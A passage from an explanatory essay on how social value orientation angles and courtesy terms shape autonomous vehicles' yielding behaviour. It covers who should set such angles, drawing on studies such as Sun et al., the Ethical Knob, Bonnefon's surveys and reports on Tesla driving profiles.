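In SocialDriveGen's tests, competitive drivers had more close interactions than prosocial ones, as intended. But every percentage is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests that there were 55 scenarios and that the difference would be 40 against 35. SocialDriveGen doesn't report how much the results vary between repeated runs. The choice of manoeuvre had a larger effect than the angle. Random proposals produced close interactions in 34.55% of scenarios (19 of 55), compared with 37 of 55 for the full method at 0°.

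The rise in task reward at lower λ is close to automatic, because lowering λ gives the task more weight in the search. The rise shows that the setting works, but not that real reckless drivers behave this way. Even the prosocial drivers reached nearly 8 m/s², which is typical of emergency braking. According to the abstract, the scenarios make driving policies more robust, but the experiments don't train or test a policy.

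### Courtesy compared with an alternative

Traffic law forbids collisions but doesn't always specify how drivers should make gaps for each other, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, point out. One way to fill this space is to ask how much worse off a car makes someone than they would otherwise have been. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, built a planner that minimises

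own cost + c × max(0, other driver's cost − their cost in the alternative)

where c sets how courteous the car is. They try three alternatives: the car isn't there, the car does whatever is best for the other driver, or the car carries on as before. The car gets no credit for making someone better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with evidence that people mind losses more than they value gains.

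The table applies their rule to the invented merge, with the car in the main lane. It assumes that the merging driver would score 0 if the car weren't there.

| Option | (own, other's) reward | Inconvenience if the alternative is no car | A fully helpful car | A car that keeps speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | (−1, −8) | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Keep speed | (0, −6) | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Yield | (−2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
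| Stop | (−7, +1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the alternative is a fully helpful car, the car yields when c is above 1/3 and stops when c is above 5. An SVO car switches at the same values of tan φ, so the two rules lead to the same choices for angles from 0° to 90°. If the alternative is no car, the car still yields when c is above 1/3 but never stops, because stopping earns no further credit. If the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, the car never yields, however large c is.

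Sun and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulation where a person wanted to turn right in front of the car. The car went first when the alternative was to carry on as before, and slowed down under the other two alternatives. Choosing the alternative therefore means deciding who is entitled to what, and no value of c can change that decision.

They considered using the other driver's cost directly, as SVO does, but feared that penalising the car for costs it hadn't caused would make it too cautious. In a single decision, though, a cost the car can't affect doesn't change which option is best. The practical difference comes from the cap, which stops the car from making sacrifices to leave others better off than they would be in the alternative.

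In another simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle while a person approached in that lane and another vehicle was behind the car. A very courteous car backed up to block the vehicle behind it until the person had passed. Its courtesy applied only to that person, so it gave no weight to delaying anyone else.

Data on human driving also give the planner some support. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80, learned a cost function from 100 of them and used it to reproduce the other 53. The paths were closer to the human ones when the cost function included courtesy. This is more convincing than a better fit to the training data, because the 53 lane changes were not used for learning. Adding courtesy also changed the other learned weights. The weight on keeping to the desired speed fell from 20,800 to 196, while the weight on avoiding sudden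 changes in acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000. Some of the smoothness of the "courteous" merges may come from the higher weight on steady acceleration.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy as how little the self-driving car changes another driver's behaviour. The method predicts what that driver would do with and without the car present, and the courtesy reward falls from 1 towards 0 as the two predictions diverge. Any change counts as an interruption, even one that helps the other driver.

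Researchers who study route choice make a similar comparison without the cap. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), each automated car's reward includes the travel time it adds for everyone else, calculated by rerunning the simulation without that car. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that this kind of reward improved traffic overall and, to the researchers' surprise, also benefited the automated cars.

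### When an extra term is worth adding

The single angle has practical advantages. Crosato and colleagues needed only two reward terms and one angle to produce cars that ranged from assertive to very cautious. A single angle also takes fewer training runs to test. Nine angles with eight runs each take 72 runs. Testing five values of an inequality penalty at every angle raises that to 360, and adding five values of a courtesy weight would raise it to 1,800. The angle is also easier to explain, because tan φ is the amount of its own reward the car will give up for each unit another driver gains. With an inequality penalty, that rate depends on who is ahead.

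Extra terms also make human drivers harder to interpret. In the invented merge, an individualist with γ above 0.5 yields, and so does someone at 30° who doesn't care about equality, so observing one merge isn't enough to tell them apart.

A reward term may not do what its name suggests. *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem* (2023) found that adding inequality terms to the rewards of traffic-light controllers shortened average journeys. But some of the best coefficients were negative, so they rewarded a controller for inequality, and the best coefficient for one term depended on whether the other was present. The shorter journeys therefore aren't evidence that fairness improves traffic.

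An engineer can sometimes keep the single angle and change what the rewards measure. For instance, squaring each driver's delay makes a 45° car choose two short delays over one twice as long. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* applies sin φ to the extra delay a vehicle causes, which accounts for its effect on others without a second setting.

If that isn't enough, the choice of term should depend on the problem. An inequality penalty is most useful where the same people keep losing, as on a side road or in an area that a fleet serves badly. Reciprocity makes sense only if the parties meet repeatedly and the car can tell whether a driver refused to cooperate or had no choice. SocialDriveGen's second setting, which can lower a driver's concern for everyone's safety, suits simulated traffic because simulations need reckless drivers, but it has little use in a car on the road. A courtesy term can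 stop a car from sacrificing too much, provided that people can agree on the alternative to compare against.

The engineer should then compare the new car with the best single-angle car, retuned for the same traffic, in scenarios new to both. As with tests of SVO itself, the comparison should include a car with an extra setting unrelated to other people.

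## Who may set the angle and within what limits

Choosing an angle is a moral decision as well as an engineering one, because it determines how much of one person's time or comfort a car will give up for someone else's. At 0° the car considers only its occupant's interests, at 45° it weighs the occupant's and the other road user's interests equally, and at 90° it considers only the other road user's. Simulations can show how cars behave at each angle, but not which trade-off is fair or who is entitled to choose it.

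### What could justify each angle

Utilitarians, who judge actions by everyone's total welfare, would choose 45° if the car measured both people's gains and losses on a fair common scale. Self-interest can lead to the same angle. In the merge where easing off takes 2 seconds from one driver and saves the other 10, someone who expects to be in each position equally often does best if every car is set to 45°. But some people are in one position much more often than the other. A lorry driver who spends whole days on the motorway makes room for others far more often than they need room themselves, and a pedestrian who never drives cannot return the favour when a car gives way.

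A car set to 0° serves only its own passengers, much as a lawyer serves only a client. People accept this from lawyers partly because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge enforces the rules. Traffic rules often don't specify who should make room for whom, and a pedestrian has no car acting on their behalf. An angle of 0° is therefore easier to defend when two automated cars meet than when a car meets someone on foot.

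Many moral philosophers think people may favour themselves to some extent without ignoring others. This view would permit a range of angles between 0° and 45°.

A setting of 90° is harder to justify. People may give away their own time, but a parent who chose this setting would also give away the time of the children in the back seat. Negative angles, under which another person's loss counts as a gain, are harder still to defend on a real road. A car can drive assertively without a negative angle, so someone who wants to discourage bullies does not need a competitive car.

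### Right of way

If the merging car in the same example can safely force its way in, it saves 10 seconds and delays the motorway driver by 2. Its utility is then 10 cos φ − 2 sin φ, which is positive at every angle from 0° up to 78.7°, including 45°. So a considerate merging car would force its way in without waiting for an offer, just as a considerate motorway driver would open the gap. Most people would call opening the gap courtesy and forcing a way in pushing in, but the utility depends only on how many seconds each driver gains or loses.

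Right of way settles who goes first, which prevents standoffs and collisions, and it works only if drivers respect it even when breaking it would save time. A defender of the formula could therefore reply that the rule exists to promote welfare. That is a good reason to follow it, but the benefit comes from drivers generally obeying it and doesn't appear in the rewards for a single merge, so an engineer has to add the rule separately.

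One way to limit the angle's effect is to let it determine only what the car gives up. A car with priority could yield according to its angle, while a car without priority would wait until the other driver made room. The car would stop for a pedestrian with legal priority, whatever its angle.

### Letting the occupant choose

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that lets passengers choose how their car weighs lives when it can't avoid harming someone. Its three basic modes are altruistic, impartial and egoistic. A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight of x and another person's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

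In their example, x is 0.6, so the passenger's risk is weighted by 0.6 and the other person's by 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing someone else. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves because that has the lower score. If the other person's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would do that instead.

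Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, so each knob position corresponds to an SVO angle φ, where tan φ = (1 − x)/x.

| Weight on the passenger's life | Equivalent angle | Highest risk of the passenger's death the car accepts to save one other person from certain death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6° | 1% |
| 0.95 | 3.0° | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 33.7° | 67% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 100% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow the most selfish settings. At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death. They leave the acceptable degree of selfishness to each legal system, and suggest that a manufacturer should be liable if its knob permits an illegal choice.

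Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on grounds of legal responsibility. The law may excuse people who harm others to escape a serious danger that they didn't create. A passenger who chose the setting might have this defence, as a human driver would, but a programmer might not, because the programmer is in no danger. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

Neither point applies well to everyday driving. The SVO angle usually determines who loses a few seconds, so nobody needs a defence based on mortal danger, and delayed drivers rarely claim compensation. The other argument for the knob, that it lets people act on their own moral convictions, applies to everyday driving too, but a driver who chooses a low angle imposes that choice on everyone they meet on the road.

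### One setting for everyone

If manufacturers choose the setting, they can test it thoroughly before selling the car. But they compete to please buyers, not the people outside the car. Contissa and colleagues expect this competition to favour cars that protect their passengers by putting other people at greater risk.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found a similar conflict in six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers, but 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people.

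Contissa and colleagues describe an opposing view by Gogoll and Müller, who argue for one mandatory setting that minimises harm because individual choice creates a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each buyer is safer in a self-protective car whatever others buy, but everyone is at greater risk if everyone buys one. In a crash that must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven is ten times as likely to be a pedestrian as the passenger, and would therefore prefer all cars to save the larger group.

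Survey participants generally opposed laws requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save pedestrians. Among 376 people, average agreement with such a law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among 393 others, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 if it was unregulated and 21 if it was regulated. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

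Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and that replacing them all would reduce this to 100 with self-protective cars or 95 with regulated cars. If 59% of drivers switched to self-protective cars, there would be 469 deaths. If only 21% switched to regulated cars, there would be 810. This calculation treats survey answers on a scale as if they were sales, which is a big assumption. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes may change and that their respondents may not represent the US population.

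Later surveys in the UK and Japan also found that any mandatory setting put off some potential buyers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* argues that a personal setting might therefore save the most lives, at least at first, by persuading more people to buy automated cars.

All these surveys concern rare crashes in which someone may die. People who refuse to buy a car that might kill them could still accept one that sometimes delays them by 2 seconds to let others go first, especially if other cars do the same for them. The argument about delayed adoption is therefore weaker for SVO. The temptation to choose selfishly remains, and it arises on every journey.

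*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and argues for having no setting. In everyday driving, having no setting isn't neutral, because if an engineer leaves other people out of the reward, the car drives at 0°. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. For SVO, the law could set a permitted range and the occupant could choose within it.

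### Who waits when some cars are considerate

In *Sharing is Caring* (2021), Buckman, Pierson and colleagues simulated a junction where a central coordinator gives vehicles time slots in order of arrival. The coordinator then swaps neighbours in the queue only if the swap raises both vehicles' SVO utilities, which count waiting time as a loss. At 45°, the vehicle in front gives up its place whenever it would lose less time than the other vehicle would save. At 30°, the other vehicle has to save more than 1.73 times what the vehicle in front loses.

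Each simulation had 12 vehicles, and the researchers ran the same 25 simulations under each policy.

| Policy | Mean wait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order of arrival | 5.25 s | |
| Swaps, all vehicles at 0° | 4.94 s | 6% |
| Swaps, a mixture of 0°, 30° and 45° | 4.43 s | 16% |
| Swaps, all vehicles at 45° | 4.07 s | 22% |

The considerate vehicles take on more of the delay. A swap can delay a vehicle at 30° or 45°, but never an individualistic one. Buckman and colleagues report that individualistic vehicles benefited more in the simulations, but judge that prosocial ones were not greatly disadvantaged.

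Owners who could choose the angle would have a reason to choose 0°. In any single swap, that setting protects them from extra delay and still lets them move up when someone else gives way. But if everyone chose it, the mean wait would be 4.94 seconds instead of 4.07. Gogoll and Müller raise the same problem about crashes, and here it is a reason to set a minimum angle for everyone.

Even when every vehicle was set to 45°, swapping tended to favour automated vehicles and increased delays for human drivers. The coordinator has no information about which way a human driver will turn, so it has to reserve every path the driver might take, and letting an automated car go first can often save time.

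The simulation also assumes that the coordinator knows each human driver's angle. It treats a swap as acceptable to a driver if the formula gives a higher utility, without any input from the driver. A driver rated at 45° might well object to losing their place, particularly if the rating came from a few seconds of driving.

### Taking advantage of considerate cars

If people know that a car will give way, they may stop giving way to it. Millard-Ball (2016) points out in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians on most streets wait for cars even when they have priority, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. If they could rely on automated cars to stop, they could cross wherever they liked. Cyclists could occupy the whole lane, and automated cars could cut in front of one another, because the other car would brake.

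A lower angle wouldn't stop pedestrians from taking advantage of the car in most cases. A car at 0° also brakes for someone who steps into the road if its own reward includes a large enough crash penalty, so pedestrians can exploit it too. The only way to stop them would be to make the car willing to risk hitting them. The angle matters more while the pedestrian is still on the pavement. A car at 80° may stop for someone who might want to cross, which gives people more opportunities to take advantage of it.

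Millard-Ball qualifies his analysis. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, he notes that pedestrians would have to recognise automated cars, which will be difficult while those cars share the road with human drivers. A robotaxi with the company's name on its doors is easier to recognise. In an interview for HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, he calls his analysis "certainly not a prediction" and says that several outcomes are possible.

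Delaying cars isn't always bad. If a pedestrian saves 20 seconds by crossing at once and the only car loses 5, a 45° car should yield. The problem arises when people cross even though they delay others by more than they save, for instance when one pedestrian saves 10 seconds and six cars lose 3 seconds each. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or could give pedestrians more of the street and move drop-off points to the edges of busy districts. The choice between those policies affects everyone who uses the street, so it shouldn't depend on the angle one manufacturer chose.

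### The people behind

When a self-driving car slows on the motorway to let another car merge, the drivers behind it may have to slow down too. If the merging driver saves 10 seconds, and the yielding driver and four drivers behind lose 2 seconds each, the time lost equals the time saved. With a fifth driver behind, yielding increases the total delay. The occupant can choose to lose 2 seconds, but the drivers behind haven't agreed to the delay.

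MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, an article about the study by Schwarting and colleagues, reports that overcautious self-driving cars already create bottlenecks at junctions and frustrate other drivers. It suggests that this caution may be why most incidents involving self-driving cars have been rear-end collisions.

Requiring consent is too strict, though. Drivers delay the people behind them whenever they park, turn across traffic or stop at a crossing, and nobody expects them to ask first. It is more reasonable to require the car to count the delay it causes. In the example, a 45° car that adds up everyone's gains and losses yields with three drivers behind it but not with five.

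Buckman and colleagues' coordinator compares only the two vehicles that would swap places, so it doesn't count the people behind them. But the researchers' mean wait includes time spent queuing behind other vehicles, and it still fell. At that junction, the benefits outweighed any extra delay to those behind, although particular drivers may have lost out.

### Driving profiles on sale

Some car buyers can already choose how assertively their car drives. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes three profiles in Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, of which Standard is the slowest. A post on the Spanish news-sharing site Menéame, *Tesla vuelve a las andadas y añade el modo Mad Max*, says that Mad Max exceeds speed limits and changes lanes more often.

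None of these reports connects the profiles with SVO. A faster profile may reflect more weight on the occupant's time, a greater tolerance of risk or just a higher target speed. MIT CSAIL said the SVO system from the 2019 study was not yet robust enough for real roads.

Tesla's driving profiles show what happens when one party chooses the driving style and another is responsible for it. Tesla used to let owners limit how far the car would exceed the speed limit. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that the company removed this option in July 2026, and TechRadar says that fixed profiles replaced it. In August, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, and the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible. TechRadar also reports that a journalist's car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone even in Standard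 mode.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, meaning it assists a driver who has to stay alert. Contissa and colleagues wanted the person responsible for a car's behaviour to choose that behaviour. Tesla has reduced the owner's control over speed, but the owner still pays any speeding fines.

Safety groups and regulators have concentrated on breaches of traffic law. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports that in trials by a Belgian road-safety group, Tesla's system broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels and tried to overtake cyclists illegally. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, adds that the system misidentified road signs, so some of the speeding may have been a mistake rather than a driving style.

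In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is reviewing a petition that claims Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The claim is still an allegation, but if it is correct, it would make little sense to blame the passenger, who isn't driving the car.

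### Limits that a regulator could check

A car could obey every speed limit and still never open a gap for anyone. To prevent that, a regulator would need a rule about courtesy, but a minimum angle would be easy to evade. The angle's effect depends on the units used to measure gains and losses, so a manufacturer could meet the minimum and still make its car less considerate by giving a lower value to every gain or loss for other people.

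A test of behaviour would be harder to evade. The regulator could require a car with priority to give up 2 seconds when this safely saves another driver 10, and could limit how much the car may delay the people behind. It could also test whether a car gives way so readily that it blocks a junction. Occupants could then choose any setting that passed. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to base cars' ethical settings on both public moral intuitions and expert judgement, an approach that might help set these limits.

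The law can also restrict which facts about people a car may use. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* discusses a German rule that a car must not take personal characteristics into account when it can't avoid endangering someone's life. The act doesn't define these characteristics or specify whether breaking a traffic rule counts as one. Extending the rule to everyday courtesy would stop a car from giving way more readily to people of a certain age or sex. It could also stop the car from allowing extra time for someone with a walking stick, unless the law let it respond to how quickly a person was moving.
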